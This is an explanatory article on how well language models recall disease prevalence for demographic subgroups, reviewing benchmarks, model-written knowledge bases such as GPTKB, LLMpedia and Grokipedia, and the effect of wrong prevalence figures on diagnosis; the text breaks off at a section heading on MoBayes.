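Thousands of documents repeat the share of people in the United States who have diabetes, but probably nobody has published the figure for 45-year-old women who don't smoke and have a body mass index of 29. Each extra factor multiplies the number of groups. Five age bands, two sexes, five racial groups, four levels of education and five income bands make 1,000 combinations, so a survey of 10,000 people would have an average of ten people in each.

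A model could try to estimate a group's prevalence by multiplying the overall prevalence by a relative risk for each factor. Suppose 10% of all adults have diabetes, compared with 20% of those over 60 and 20% of those who are obese. Doubling the 10% once for age and once for obesity gives 40% for obese people over 60. But if older people are more often obese, this calculation counts part of the risk twice. It also assumes that obesity raises the risk by the same factor at every age.

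Plečko and colleagues use a 45-year-old woman like this one to illustrate why such knowledge matters, but their benchmark doesn't quite test it. The benchmark includes body mass index only as a single factor, and smoking only as something to predict, never as a risk factor for a disease.

### Two ways of asking

In one method, Plečko and colleagues ask a model a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with the answers labelled A and B. They then read off the model's probability for each letter as the next token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.01 and "no" has 0.03, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the model's figure is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Because models sometimes favour a particular letter, the researchers repeat the question with the answers in a different order and average the results.

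The other method is to ask the model directly for the probability that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The model picks one of 22 options: 0%, 100%, or one of 20 ranges, each five percentage points wide. A range counts as its midpoint, so an answer of 5% to 10% counts as 7.5%.

### Computing a score

The score depends on the distance between the model's figures and the survey's:

*D* = Σₓ P(*x*) Σᵧ |P̃(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x*)|

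Here *x* is a group and P(*x*) is its share of the population, *y* is an answer, P is the true probability and P̃ is the model's. The score is

100 × max(0, 1 − *D*/*D*₀)

where *D*₀ is the distance for an answer that requires no knowledge. For the many-factor tasks, which all have yes-or-no outcomes, there are two such answers, and *D*₀ comes from whichever is closer to the truth. One is 50% for every group. The other is 0% for every group, or 100% if more than half of the population has the condition. The full scheme also allows for sampling error, and gives 100 to any set of figures that a statistical test could not tell apart from the survey's.

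In the invented example below, 10% of adults have diabetes. Two models each pick a range for every age group, and the last column shows the result if a model always stated the population average.

| Age group | Share of adults | True prevalence | Model A | Model B | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 4% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 45 to 64 | 30% | 12% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 22% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 10% |
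| Average error (points) | | | 4.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Score | | | 55 | 5 | 40 |

Model A's errors are 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5 points. Weighted by group size, the average error is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.5 points. The formula counts each error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so *D* is 0.09. Answering 0% for everyone gives an average error of 10 points and a distance of 0.20. Answering 50% gives a distance of 0.80, so *D*₀ is the smaller of the two, 0.20. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.09/0.20) = 55.

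For any condition that affects less than a quarter of the population, and less than half of every group, this simplifies to

score = 100 × (1 − average error ÷ overall prevalence)

So a score of 33 for a disease with a prevalence of 12% means the model is off by 8 percentage points on average.

Model B's figures reflect fairly well how diabetes varies with age. They rise by 10 percentage points from each age group to the next, while the true figures rise by 8 and then 10. But Model B's figures are all about 10 points too high, so it scores 5. The constant answer of 10% scores 40, even though it contains no information about age.

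### The results

| Best average score of any model | One factor | Two to five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 22 | 17 |
| Direct request for a probability | 41 | 33 |

These scores come from open models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a subset of 63 many-factor tasks, but always stating the true population average would have scored 46 on those tasks. Plečko and colleagues note that if they had used that baseline as the zero point, every model's score would have dropped close to zero.

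That baseline requires knowing the correct average, but someone compiling a medical reference can look it up. Applying one published average to everybody would have done better than asking these models for a separate figure for each group.

The table's two columns may not be on the same scale, so the difference between them may not mean that extra factors make questions harder. Plečko and colleagues say they added the all-or-nothing answer as a baseline for the many-factor tasks. If the only baseline is 50%, Model B's score in the example above rises from 5 to 76. Within the many-factor tasks, scores did not clearly decline as the number of factors rose, which Plečko and colleagues attribute to having too few tasks of each size.

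Models did best on arrests, census questions, college degrees and occupations. For three of these four, the agencies publish the exact breakdowns on their websites, which suggests that models were recalling published tables. Plečko and colleagues looked for memorization by checking whether models were more certain about the questions they got right, as they might be if they had seen the questions in training. They found no sign of it, but this check could miss a model that had learned a table without seeing a question about it.

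Training on individual cases didn't help much either. The researchers had a model turn 2,500 respondents' records from each of two surveys into short life stories, then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the stories. When they asked directly for probabilities, neither model improved on any of the 33 many-factor tasks from either survey. This is weak evidence about what a larger model could learn from far more text, because the stories covered so few people spread over so many groups.

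### Why web access did not help

GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 of the 63 tasks, and did so again on all 11 when Plečko and colleagues repeated them with web search switched on. This is limited evidence about whether retrieval fixes subgroup figures for diseases, because none of the 11 tasks was about a disease. Eight were about marijuana use, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes, mostly broken down by combinations of education, sex, age and race. A search may well find no page with such a table.

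The scoring could also have hidden an improvement. Any set of answers further from the truth than the baseline gets zero, so the average error could fall from three times the baseline's to just above it without changing the score.

The surveys are public, so a model that can run code could download the records and count the people in each group. That would be a better test of how much tools can help with these questions than a web search.

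### What a low score does and does not establish

The results from the yes-or-no method are poor evidence for Plečko and colleagues' conclusion that language models do not contain knowledge of these distributions. Suppose a model has learned that 12% of some group have diabetes, and somebody asks it whether a person in that group has diabetes. The best single answer is "no", and a model trained to give the best answer will put nearly all its probability on "no", so its figure for the group will be close to 0%. If it does this for every group, it scores zero, the same as the know-nothing baseline, even if it has learned every rate exactly.

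Other work also suggests that answer probabilities are a poor guide to rates. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), GPT-4o guessed Florida voters' race from their names, and its raw probabilities were overconfident, missing the true frequencies by an average of 16 percentage points. A simple statistical model trained on labels from an LLM missed by 3 points. But no method of asking works best in every case. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared several methods on opinion surveys, and answer probabilities, after a correction fitted to real responses, gave the closest match in 10 of 24 settings. In *PromptNCE* (2026), changing the prompt raised the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4's conditional probabilities and human ones from 0.21 to 0.45 on one dataset and made no difference on another.

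The direct method is better evidence because the model has to give a probability. Its five-point ranges lower even a well-informed model's score, but not by much for common conditions. If the true values are spread evenly within the ranges, the midpoint is off by 1.25 percentage points on average. At a prevalence of 12%, that takes about 10 points off a perfect score, far too little to explain a score of 33. The ranges make the test useless for rare diseases. If 1% of every group has a disease, the closest options are 0% and 2.5%, and both score zero.

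The wording of the questions may matter more. The marijuana question does not specify a country or a year, while all the reference values are for the United States, mostly from 2021 to 2023. A model that gives a worldwide figure, or that counts undiagnosed diabetes when the survey counted only diagnoses, will be marked wrong even if it recalled its figure correctly. A model might also reproduce the pattern across groups but get the overall level wrong, like Model B.

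Post-training and caution about race and sex also don't seem to explain the models' poor results. Post-training might have distorted what the models learned from text, but the chat versions did as well as or better than their base versions. Developers train models to be careful about race and sex, but scores on the 118 of 169 tasks that mention either one were only slightly lower than on the rest.

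The direct method shows that these models gave inaccurate subgroup figures, although some of the errors may be in the overall level of risk rather than in the differences between groups. The result covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Recall of hard facts has improved a lot since then, as the Artificial Analysis scores show, so a current model would probably do better here too. It's less clear how much better, because more training on published text does not help with a breakdown that nobody has published.

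Plečko and colleagues extend their conclusion to causes, citing a theorem that without the correct observed distribution, there is no guarantee that a model will correctly infer the effects of an intervention, such as getting people to stop smoking. This limits what a model can derive, but it can still repeat a published result. A model may correctly recall from a trial report that a drug halves the risk of stroke while giving the wrong figure for how common strokes are among 60-year-olds.

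### Subgroup figures that contradict the total

Readers can detect some errors in subgroup figures without a reference value, because the average of all the groups' figures, weighted by group size, must equal the overall prevalence. Model B's three figures have a weighted average of 19.5%. If its figure for diabetes prevalence among all adults were 10%, at least one of the four figures would have to be wrong.

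In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for the probability that a patient had a condition such as diabetes or structural heart disease, then for the probability given one more fact about the patient, and for how likely that fact was. The answers were typically much less consistent with one another than those of an ordinary statistical model fitted to the same data. No language model did best throughout.

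The study also helps show whether models have information that their stated probabilities leave out. In a separate session, Yamin and colleagues asked each model to diagnose the patient, rule the condition out or defer. If a stated probability reflected all the model's relevant information, adding its decision would not improve predictions of who had the condition. For Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, adding the decision cut the prediction error by about 30%, so its stated probabilities left out a good deal. For GPT-5, it cut the error by less than 1%. If this holds more widely, a strong model's wrong figures are mostly due to information it lacks, and clever prompting won't produce better ones.

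Subgroup figures that average out correctly can still be wrong, because an overestimate for one group can offset an underestimate for another. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes this problem in survey answers written by models, where the population average can be correct even though the differences between subgroups are distorted. A reader who checks only the overall prevalence on a page therefore learns little about whether the subgroup figures are accurate.

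### Cross-Care: which group a model links with a disease

An older benchmark, *Cross-Care* (2024), looked at where skewed subgroup figures might come from. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used to train models, for the names of 89 diseases and counted how often words for racial groups and genders appeared nearby. White people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases, and men were the gender mentioned most often for 59.

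They then took models trained only on the Pile and ranked the groups for each disease by the probability each model gave to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 diseases, they could compare these rankings with official US prevalence figures. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of groups, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

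For the models trained on the Pile, τ against real prevalence was near zero at every size. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 models in four languages. The median τ was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33, so even the best ranking put only about two in three pairs in the right order. Extra training on medical text did not fix this. The ranking also changed with the language of the prompt. Llama and Mistral models favoured women in Chinese and men in French, although the US prevalence is the same in any language.

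Chen and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their stated finding that the models copied the skew in the text. Rankings usually matched the text better than they matched reality, especially for gender. But agreement on which racial group came first was generally poor, and larger models followed the text less closely than smaller ones on gender. The counts are also rough, because "white" in "white blood cells" counted as a mention of race.

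A more basic problem with the comparison is that the test sentence describes who most patients are, while the reference values measure how common the disease is within each group. Suppose one group makes up 60% of the population and 8% of its members have a disease, while another makes up 1% and has a prevalence of 16%. The disease is twice as common in the small group, but the large group has 30 times as many patients. A model that gives the highest probability to "patients are usually White" may therefore be right and still get a bad score. Indigenous people often had the highest prevalence in the official figures but are a small share of the US population, so this mismatch could explain much of the low correlation on race. It can't explain the results for gender as easily, because men and women are similar in number.

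### Skew in newer models

Later studies have asked models to invent patients, and the models often turn differences between groups into near certainties. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) notes that depression and anxiety disorders are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, yet models made almost every such patient female. Real prevalence can explain this if a model picks the more likely sex every time, though the paper argues that it cannot. A model may therefore recall the ratio correctly even when its invented patients would give a badly wrong estimate of it.

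Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, had five models write 100 patient cases for each of ten diseases and told them to follow the real US distributions. All five departed from the real racial distribution for every disease, GPT-4.1 the least and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. Part of the error could again come from how models choose words. The temperature was set to 0.7, which makes likely words even likelier. If a model chose between two words with a true ratio of 2 to 1, that setting alone would make the ratio 2.7 to 1.

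A test can avoid that problem by naming a group and asking for a figure, instead of naming a disease and asking for a group. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) gave four inexpensive models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, descriptions of people from 120 demographic groups. The models had to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, with the answers that were statistically likely for each person. Average scores were between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high in every group that could be compared with NHANES. Using a more recent survey reduced the errors by about a point but did not remove any of them.

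The averages also show which differences between groups the models reproduced. These gaps are calculated from Keough's published figures:

| Difference in average score | Real (NHANES) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| Hispanic minus White | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Low income minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |

The gap between women and men is about right, although both scores are about four points too high, which is the same kind of error as Model B's. The gap between rich and poor is more than twice the real one, partly because the descriptions said that the low-income people were enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. But the models still exaggerated the gap, which is 3.29 when the comparison uses real people who are both poor and on Medicaid.

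The racial gaps disappear, but the study's design may be part of the reason. Keough's design gives every racial group the same mix of incomes, which the real population does not have. If income differences explain some of the real gap between Black and White Americans, that gap should be smaller in the simulation.

Models can also recall a pattern but apply it badly. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes how three models handled symptoms that could indicate idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age. The models favoured this diagnosis in younger women and treated their cases as less urgent than those of men with the same symptoms. The difference disappeared at age 65, when the condition is much rarer. This pattern roughly matches the epidemiology, but a more dangerous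 condition still needs to be considered even when another diagnosis is likely.

For anyone who wants to store such figures, the instability in Keough's results may matter as much as the bias. At the models' default settings, a third of the simulated patients moved to a different severity category when the same prompt ran twice. Correcting for race, income and the other characteristics separately would not have fixed the averages, because the error for a combination of characteristics was not the sum of the separate errors. A correction that was right for women overall and for poor people overall still missed the average for particular combinations by about 0.4 points.

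## Knowledge bases written entirely from a model's memory: GPTKB and LLMpedia

Since 2025, researchers at the Dresden University of Technology and their colleagues have collected more than 100 million statements that language models generated from memory, and published the results as knowledge bases that anyone can browse. Their purpose was to study the models, so they also checked samples for accuracy. Those checks are some of the best evidence on how reliable an encyclopedia of recalled facts would be, although they cover very little medicine.

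### How GPTKB drew 100 million statements out of GPT-4.1

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, describe a knowledge base made of *triples*, statements with a subject, a relation and an object. In one of them the subject is the Merlion statue in Singapore, the relation is "height" and the object is "8.6 metres". The researchers extracted the triples from GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's strongest models in mid-2025, as follows:

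1. They asked the model for triples about one starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Software forced the output into the right format.
2. The model sorted the objects of those triples into names of things, such as a university, and plain values, such as a date or a quantity.
3. Each new name joined a queue, and the model wrote triples about it in turn. The researchers repeated this until they had gone ten layers out from Bush.
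4. A program then merged relations with similar names, which cut their number from 936,000 to 381,000. It did the same for the types of thing that the subjects belong to.

The run produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. It took 18 days and cost $14,136, or about a dollar for every 7,000 triples.

A triple has little room for a disease statistic. "Schizophrenia, prevalence, 1%" omits the population, the year, the case definition and the type of prevalence. A model can put a missing detail in the relation's name, as with "distanceToDresden" in a later version of GPTKB, but a prevalence with all four details would need a very long name. Merging relations with similar names can also introduce errors. In GPTKB v1.5, the program merged "founder" with "founder of", which point in opposite directions. Merging "prevalence" with "incidence" would be a harder mistake to notice, because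 both take a number.

### Wrong values on real subjects

Hu and colleagues had a language model check 1,000 random triples against web search results. It rated 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were true and 14% false. Most of the triples that nobody could judge true or false made no sense as statements.

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these, the object was wrong. One triple gives William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Another nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent, and the last nine had a relation that made little sense. Some of the 50 may be true statements about obscure people, but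 most of the errors that Ghosh and colleagues could confirm were wrong values attached to real subjects. A wrong prevalence would look the same, with a real disease, a sensible relation and a believable number.

Accuracy varied somewhat by field, with 76% for locations, 71% for science and 68% for sports. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that business and sports did worst because their facts are more often numbers and go out of date sooner. If so, disease figures should also be less accurate than average, but the audit did not test numbers separately.

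GPTKB is also inconsistent. If it lists one person as another's spouse, it should also list the reverse, but it does so for only 16% of marriages. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing half of 100 such pairs. It gave the right name for 9%, no name for 13% and a hallucinated answer for the rest. At least 2% of GPTKB's entries also duplicate another entry under a different name. A disease listed as both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" could therefore have two pages with different prevalences.

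### How much of GPTKB 2.0's improvement is real

For the 2026 version, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) gave every entry an identifier and a short description written by the model. When a new triple mentioned a name, a model compared it with similar existing entries and decided whether it referred to one of them. This keeps Munich the city separate from *Munich* the film.

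| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model use | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| People's verdicts | 75% true, 14% false | 94.5% true, 2.0% false |
| Model judge, given descriptions | no descriptions exist | 92.8% true, 0.5% false |
| Model judge, without descriptions | 75.5% true, 19.5% false | 80.0% true, 7.7% false |

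The rise from 75% to 94.5% is partly a result of how the check worked. For the last row, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) repeated the automatic check in *GPTKB 2.0* without showing the judge the descriptions. Descriptions can affect the verdict because, for example, a statement that Munich came out in 2005 looks false to anyone who doesn't know that it refers to the film. Since v1.5 has no descriptions, the fairer comparison is between 75.5% and 80.0%, although the search method also changed. A manual test also gave a figure below 94.5%. While choosing a model, the researchers checked 200 triples without descriptions, and 83.5% of those from GPT-5.1 were true. The share of false statements still fell by more than half on any comparison.

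That test also shows that asking a model for as much as possible produces more doubtful statements. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, typically gave 8 triples per subject, 86.5% of them true, while GPT-5.1 gave 47. At their respective accuracies, that means about one doubtful statement per subject from the small model and about eight from the large one. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 because it covered far more, which is reasonable for studying a model but questionable for a medical reference.

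The new version still has no references for individual triples, and its facts date from GPT-5.1's training. Updating them means running the process again with a newer model.

Building such a knowledge base has become easy. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a free web tool that can build one on any topic, from almost any model. One of its examples, about San Francisco, had a budget of $30. The tool records the model's choices, so users can see why two names were merged, but only 78% of the merges in the researchers' sample were correct. Most of the incorrect ones joined related but distinct things. A disease knowledge base built this way might combine two types of diabetes. Giordano and colleagues say that the tool does not guarantee correct facts and that checking them requires outside evidence.

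### How LLMpedia produced 1.3 million articles

People read articles more often than triples, and Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used the same approach to write a whole encyclopedia, *LLMpedia*, again starting from Vannevar Bush. For each subject, the model proposed six or seven section headings, then wrote an article to fit them, with links to other subjects. A program collected the links and removed variant spellings. The model then discarded general terms such as "engineer" and merged different names for the same thing. Each remaining subject got a new article.

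OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way. The 70 million links in those articles led to 1.06 million new subjects. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 120,000 articles each, and smaller experiments added about 28,000. The whole project, including the checks, cost about $3,500 in fees to model providers, plus computing time on the researchers' own machines for the open models.

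The articles have no references because the model was instructed not to include any. Saeed and Razniewski also left out a step that made the articles more accurate. In a trial on 500 articles, they had the model write a fact sheet before each article and keep only facts it was at least 75% confident of. The refuted share fell from 4.5% to 3.6% and the unverifiable share from 6.0% to 3.4%. The step would have added about $850 per million articles, which is probably worth paying for anyone publishing medical figures.

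### Splitting, retrieving and verifying

An article can contain both true and false claims, so Saeed and Razniewski checked individual claims. Their method follows earlier tests of long answers and has three steps.

A model judge, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from the article. Each claim must state one fact, name its subject and make sense on its own. The judge skips opinions and vague or hedged statements.

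In the retrieval step, a program looks for evidence using only the subject's name. It first fetches the subject's Wikipedia article. In a second round, it searches the web, excluding Wikipedia, and takes up to three pages, preferring those from a list of 133 trusted sites. The list includes the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and PubMed, an index of medical research.

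**Verify.** The judge compares each claim with the evidence. The claim is *supported* if the evidence states or directly implies it, and *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it. Otherwise the claim is *unverifiable*, which Saeed and Razniewski call "insufficient". The instructions stress that a page's failure to mention something never refutes a claim.

Searching by name alone prevents the article's claims from influencing which evidence is found. The GPTKB audit instead searched for the subject together with the object. For a disease figure, that would mean searching for the disease and the claimed number, which favours pages that happen to contain the number. But a search by name may miss the page that would settle the claim, because general pages about a disease often contain little information about how common it is.

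The method has other weaknesses for disease figures. An average gpt-5-mini article runs to nearly 900 words, so its one prevalence figure may not be among the ten claims. A careful sentence with a range and a caveat that estimates differ might not count as a claim, while a bare "1%" would. The instructions also set no tolerance for numerical differences, so the judge has to decide whether 1% in an article is incompatible with 0.7% in the evidence.

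### How the model judge compared with a person

Saeed and Razniewski asked one human annotator to review 129 of the judge's verdicts, with equal numbers of each kind. The annotator saw the same evidence as the judge, and the table shows how often the two agreed.

| Judge's verdict | Wikipedia evidence (33 of each) | Web evidence (10 of each) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| Refuted | 81.8% | 70.0% |
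| Unverifiable | 93.9% | 90.0% |
| Overall | 87.9% | 84.4% |

The judge was least reliable when it labeled a claim false. These verdicts are difficult because they require distinguishing a page that contradicts the claim from one that omits it.

These percentages are probably too high, since the annotator saw each verdict before agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some also cannot be right. Agreement of 93.3% is impossible with only ten claims. Agreement of 81.8% on 33 refuted claims means the annotator also called 27 of them refuted, but the paper gives the annotator's total for that class as 24.

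Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, because the annotator's totals for Wikipedia evidence (37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable) are close to 33 each. But the sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, while only about 1% of the encyclopedia's claims are refuted, so mistakes among refuted claims are too few to offset mistakes among supported ones. An auditor can correct an error rate for a judge's mistakes only if there are trustworthy figures for each class.

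### What the audit found

| gpt-5-mini articles | Evidence | Subjects with evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Two links from Bush | Wikipedia | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| Six links from Bush | Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, subjects not in Wikipedia | Web | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

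The percentages leave out subjects for which the program found no evidence. If those count as unconfirmed, the supported share for subjects outside Wikipedia drops from 57.6% to about 41%.

Only 7% of all subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, even though the models all started from Bush. For subjects not covered by all three, Wikipedia supported 79% of gpt-5-mini's claims, 78% of DeepSeek's and 65% of Llama's. These samples come from the first 120,000 articles, which are closer to Bush and cover better-known subjects.

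Saeed and Razniewski emphasize that 68.4% is more than 21 points below what such models score on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam. This gap is weak evidence about accuracy, because answers that lose marks on MMLU are wrong, whereas most of the claims that count against the model here are ones that a single Wikipedia article neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Two readings of "unverifiable"

The audit alone shows only that between 1.2% and 31.7% of the claims that Wikipedia could have covered are false. The lower figure assumes that every unverifiable claim in the random sample is true, and the higher figure assumes that every one is false.

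Saeed and Razniewski favour the first reading, in which the models recall more facts than the evidence covers. The refuted share never exceeds 2%, however far a subject is from Bush, while the unverifiable share grows as Wikipedia's coverage shrinks. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the browsing site, gives the example of an article about a computational linguistics conference. Wikipedia supported four of the article's claims and left six unverifiable, but web pages then confirmed five of those six.

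The low refuted share is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because sources seldom contradict invented details. If an article credits a chemist with a prize she never won, her biography won't mention that she didn't win it, so the claim counts as unverifiable. Invented details would therefore produce the same pattern as obscure but true ones. Among the claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted, the average share refuted also rose, from 1.3% two links from Bush to 3.5% six links away. That is still low, but it suggests that accuracy falls somewhat as subjects become more obscure.

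GPTKB offers a rough way to choose between the readings, because its judge searched for each statement separately. Its accuracy held steady at about 75% as subjects became more obscure, which supports Saeed and Razniewski's reading, but a fifth of the statements were false. LLMpedia's overall error rate would be about 7% if a fifth of its unverifiable claims were also false. This is only a guess, because GPTKB came from a different model and its judge had no separate verdict for missing evidence. The companion paper acknowledges that an unverifiable claim may be obscure knowledge or a plausible hallucination.

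Suppose an article says that a rare disease affects 3 in 100,000 Europeans, and none of the pages fetched confirms it. The figure may still be correct, because the program searched only for the name of the disease and may have missed a journal article that reports it. But the model may also have guessed, and a believable guess is hard to refute. For example, a page that reports 5 in 100,000 for Japan does not contradict a claim about Europe.

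If a careful search of the medical literature finds no prevalence figure for the disease in Europe, probably nobody has measured it, in which case the model can't have learned it. Nobody can know a prevalence until somebody has counted cases, and people who count cases usually publish the result where a search can find it. A minor politician's violin playing is different, because it could be real without any website mentioning it. The audit's rule that a claim is never refuted just because sources don't mention it is sensible after a quick look at three web pages, but after a proper literature search, an editor should treat an unsupported prevalence as invented and delete it.

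### Why neither rate applies to medicine

When Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 random GPTKB entries by field, 60.0% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts and none to health. That result is compatible with a true health share of up to about 0.3%, or 18,000 entries, so GPTKB may still contain thousands of pages on health. But even if every statement on those pages were wrong, the errors would change GPTKB's overall accuracy of 75% by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

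LLMpedia probably has few articles on diseases because of how it chooses subjects. Its filter accepts people, organizations, places, events, works, laws, awards and institutions, and its instructions for writing articles forbid links to general concepts. Diabetes therefore probably doesn't qualify for an article, although the American Diabetes Association does. Disease figures could still appear in articles about hospitals, charities or drug companies.

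When the audit's judge refutes a claim, it assigns one of twelve error types, including "numerical". However, the paper gives no results by error type or for medicine. About 1% of the 20,092 claims in the public audit were refuted, which is only about 200 claims across all error types. Readers could learn very little about prevalence figures from even a complete list of the numerical errors. A test of clinical figures needs a sample of clinical figures, although it could use the same method and many of the same trusted sites.

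### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with an undisclosed method

GPTKB and LLMpedia are research projects with published methods. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is meant for ordinary readers and has more than 6 million articles. The company's Grok model writes them, but xAI has not disclosed how. Saeed and Razniewski found an article that still contained traces of the model's calls to external tools, which suggests that Grokipedia retrieves at least some of its material and that its figures do not come purely from the model's memory. Its articles also cite sources, unlike LLMpedia's.

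Retrieval has not made Grokipedia clearly more accurate than LLMpedia. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, Wikipedia supported 79% of Grokipedia's claims and refuted 1.8%, compared with 86% and 0.8% for LLMpedia. Checking claims against web evidence narrowed the gap in supported claims to three percentage points. Saeed and Razniewski, who ran the comparison, also created LLMpedia. They checked ten claims per article, which cover a much smaller share of a Grokipedia article, which averages over 7,000 words, than of a 2,000-word LLMpedia article.

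Studies of Grokipedia's sources seem to conflict. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared matching articles, 1,000 of them heavily revised and 200 on core topics, and found in both sets that academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also had fewer citations per thousand words. But *What did Elon change?* (2025) found notably more academic sources on Grokipedia, along with more content written by ordinary users. That comparison covers only the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cites most, so both results could be true if Grokipedia draws its academic sources from a few large sites. The lower density of citations may matter more to a reader trying to trace a prevalence, because a figure is less likely to have a source nearby.

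Evidence about its health articles is mostly anecdotal. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta criticizes the entry on vaccines and autism for prominently featuring discredited authors with retracted papers.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalism professor Bill Adair (2026) checked Grokipedia's article about him. He counted 32 errors in 5,600 words, although the article was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. He attributes only seven of the errors to outright invention. A second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name, which is the kind of mistake that GPTKB 2.0's descriptions are meant to prevent.

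Correcting such errors was impossible for much of 2026. Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, and Grok used to decide on most of them within minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions after about 24 April and more than 13,000 suggestions waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September, but many articles remain out of date.

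For about five months, a disease figure outdated by a new survey would have stayed on the site, even if a reader had pointed out the error. Such a figure can also spread beyond the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. Someone who asks one of those systems how common a disease is may get Grokipedia's outdated number, with a link that makes it look well sourced.

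## A diagnostic tool built on probabilities a model recalled

Someone who reads a wrong prevalence in an encyclopedia may never use it, but a diagnostic program uses every number it contains, and the patient sees only the diagnosis. *Statistics, Not Scale* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a program, MoBayes. One version used probabilities recalled by a language model.

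### What a wrong frequency does to a calculation

Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its *sensitivity*) and is negative for 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*). If the prevalence is 1%, a group of 10,000 people includes 100 with the disease, of whom 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 990 also test positive. A positive result therefore means a 90 in 1,080 chance of disease, or 8%. If the prevalence is 5%, the same calculation gives 450 in 1,400, or 32%. A doctor who recalls a prevalence of 5% when it is really 1% will overestimate the patient's risk about fourfold, even if she knows the test's accuracy exactly.

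Further evidence shrinks the error. Each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9 (90% ÷ 10%), so a second independent positive raises the two probabilities to 45% and 81%, and a third raises them to 88% and 97%. A wrong prevalence distorts the result most when there is little other evidence, as in screening or at the start of a consultation.

In drug safety, a wrong figure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 30 people taking a new drug develop a disease over 200,000 person-years, which is 15 cases per 100,000. If the background rate is 10 per 100,000, we would expect only 20 cases, and chance alone would produce 30 or more about 2% of the time, which is a warning sign. If the background rate is 20, we would expect 40 cases, and the same 30 look reassuring. The Sanofi study asked a chatbot for this kind of background rate. If a chatbot recalled 20 when the true rate was 10, its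 answer could hide a real harm, and nobody would have a reason to recheck the number because the result looked reassuring.

### How MoBayes reaches a diagnosis

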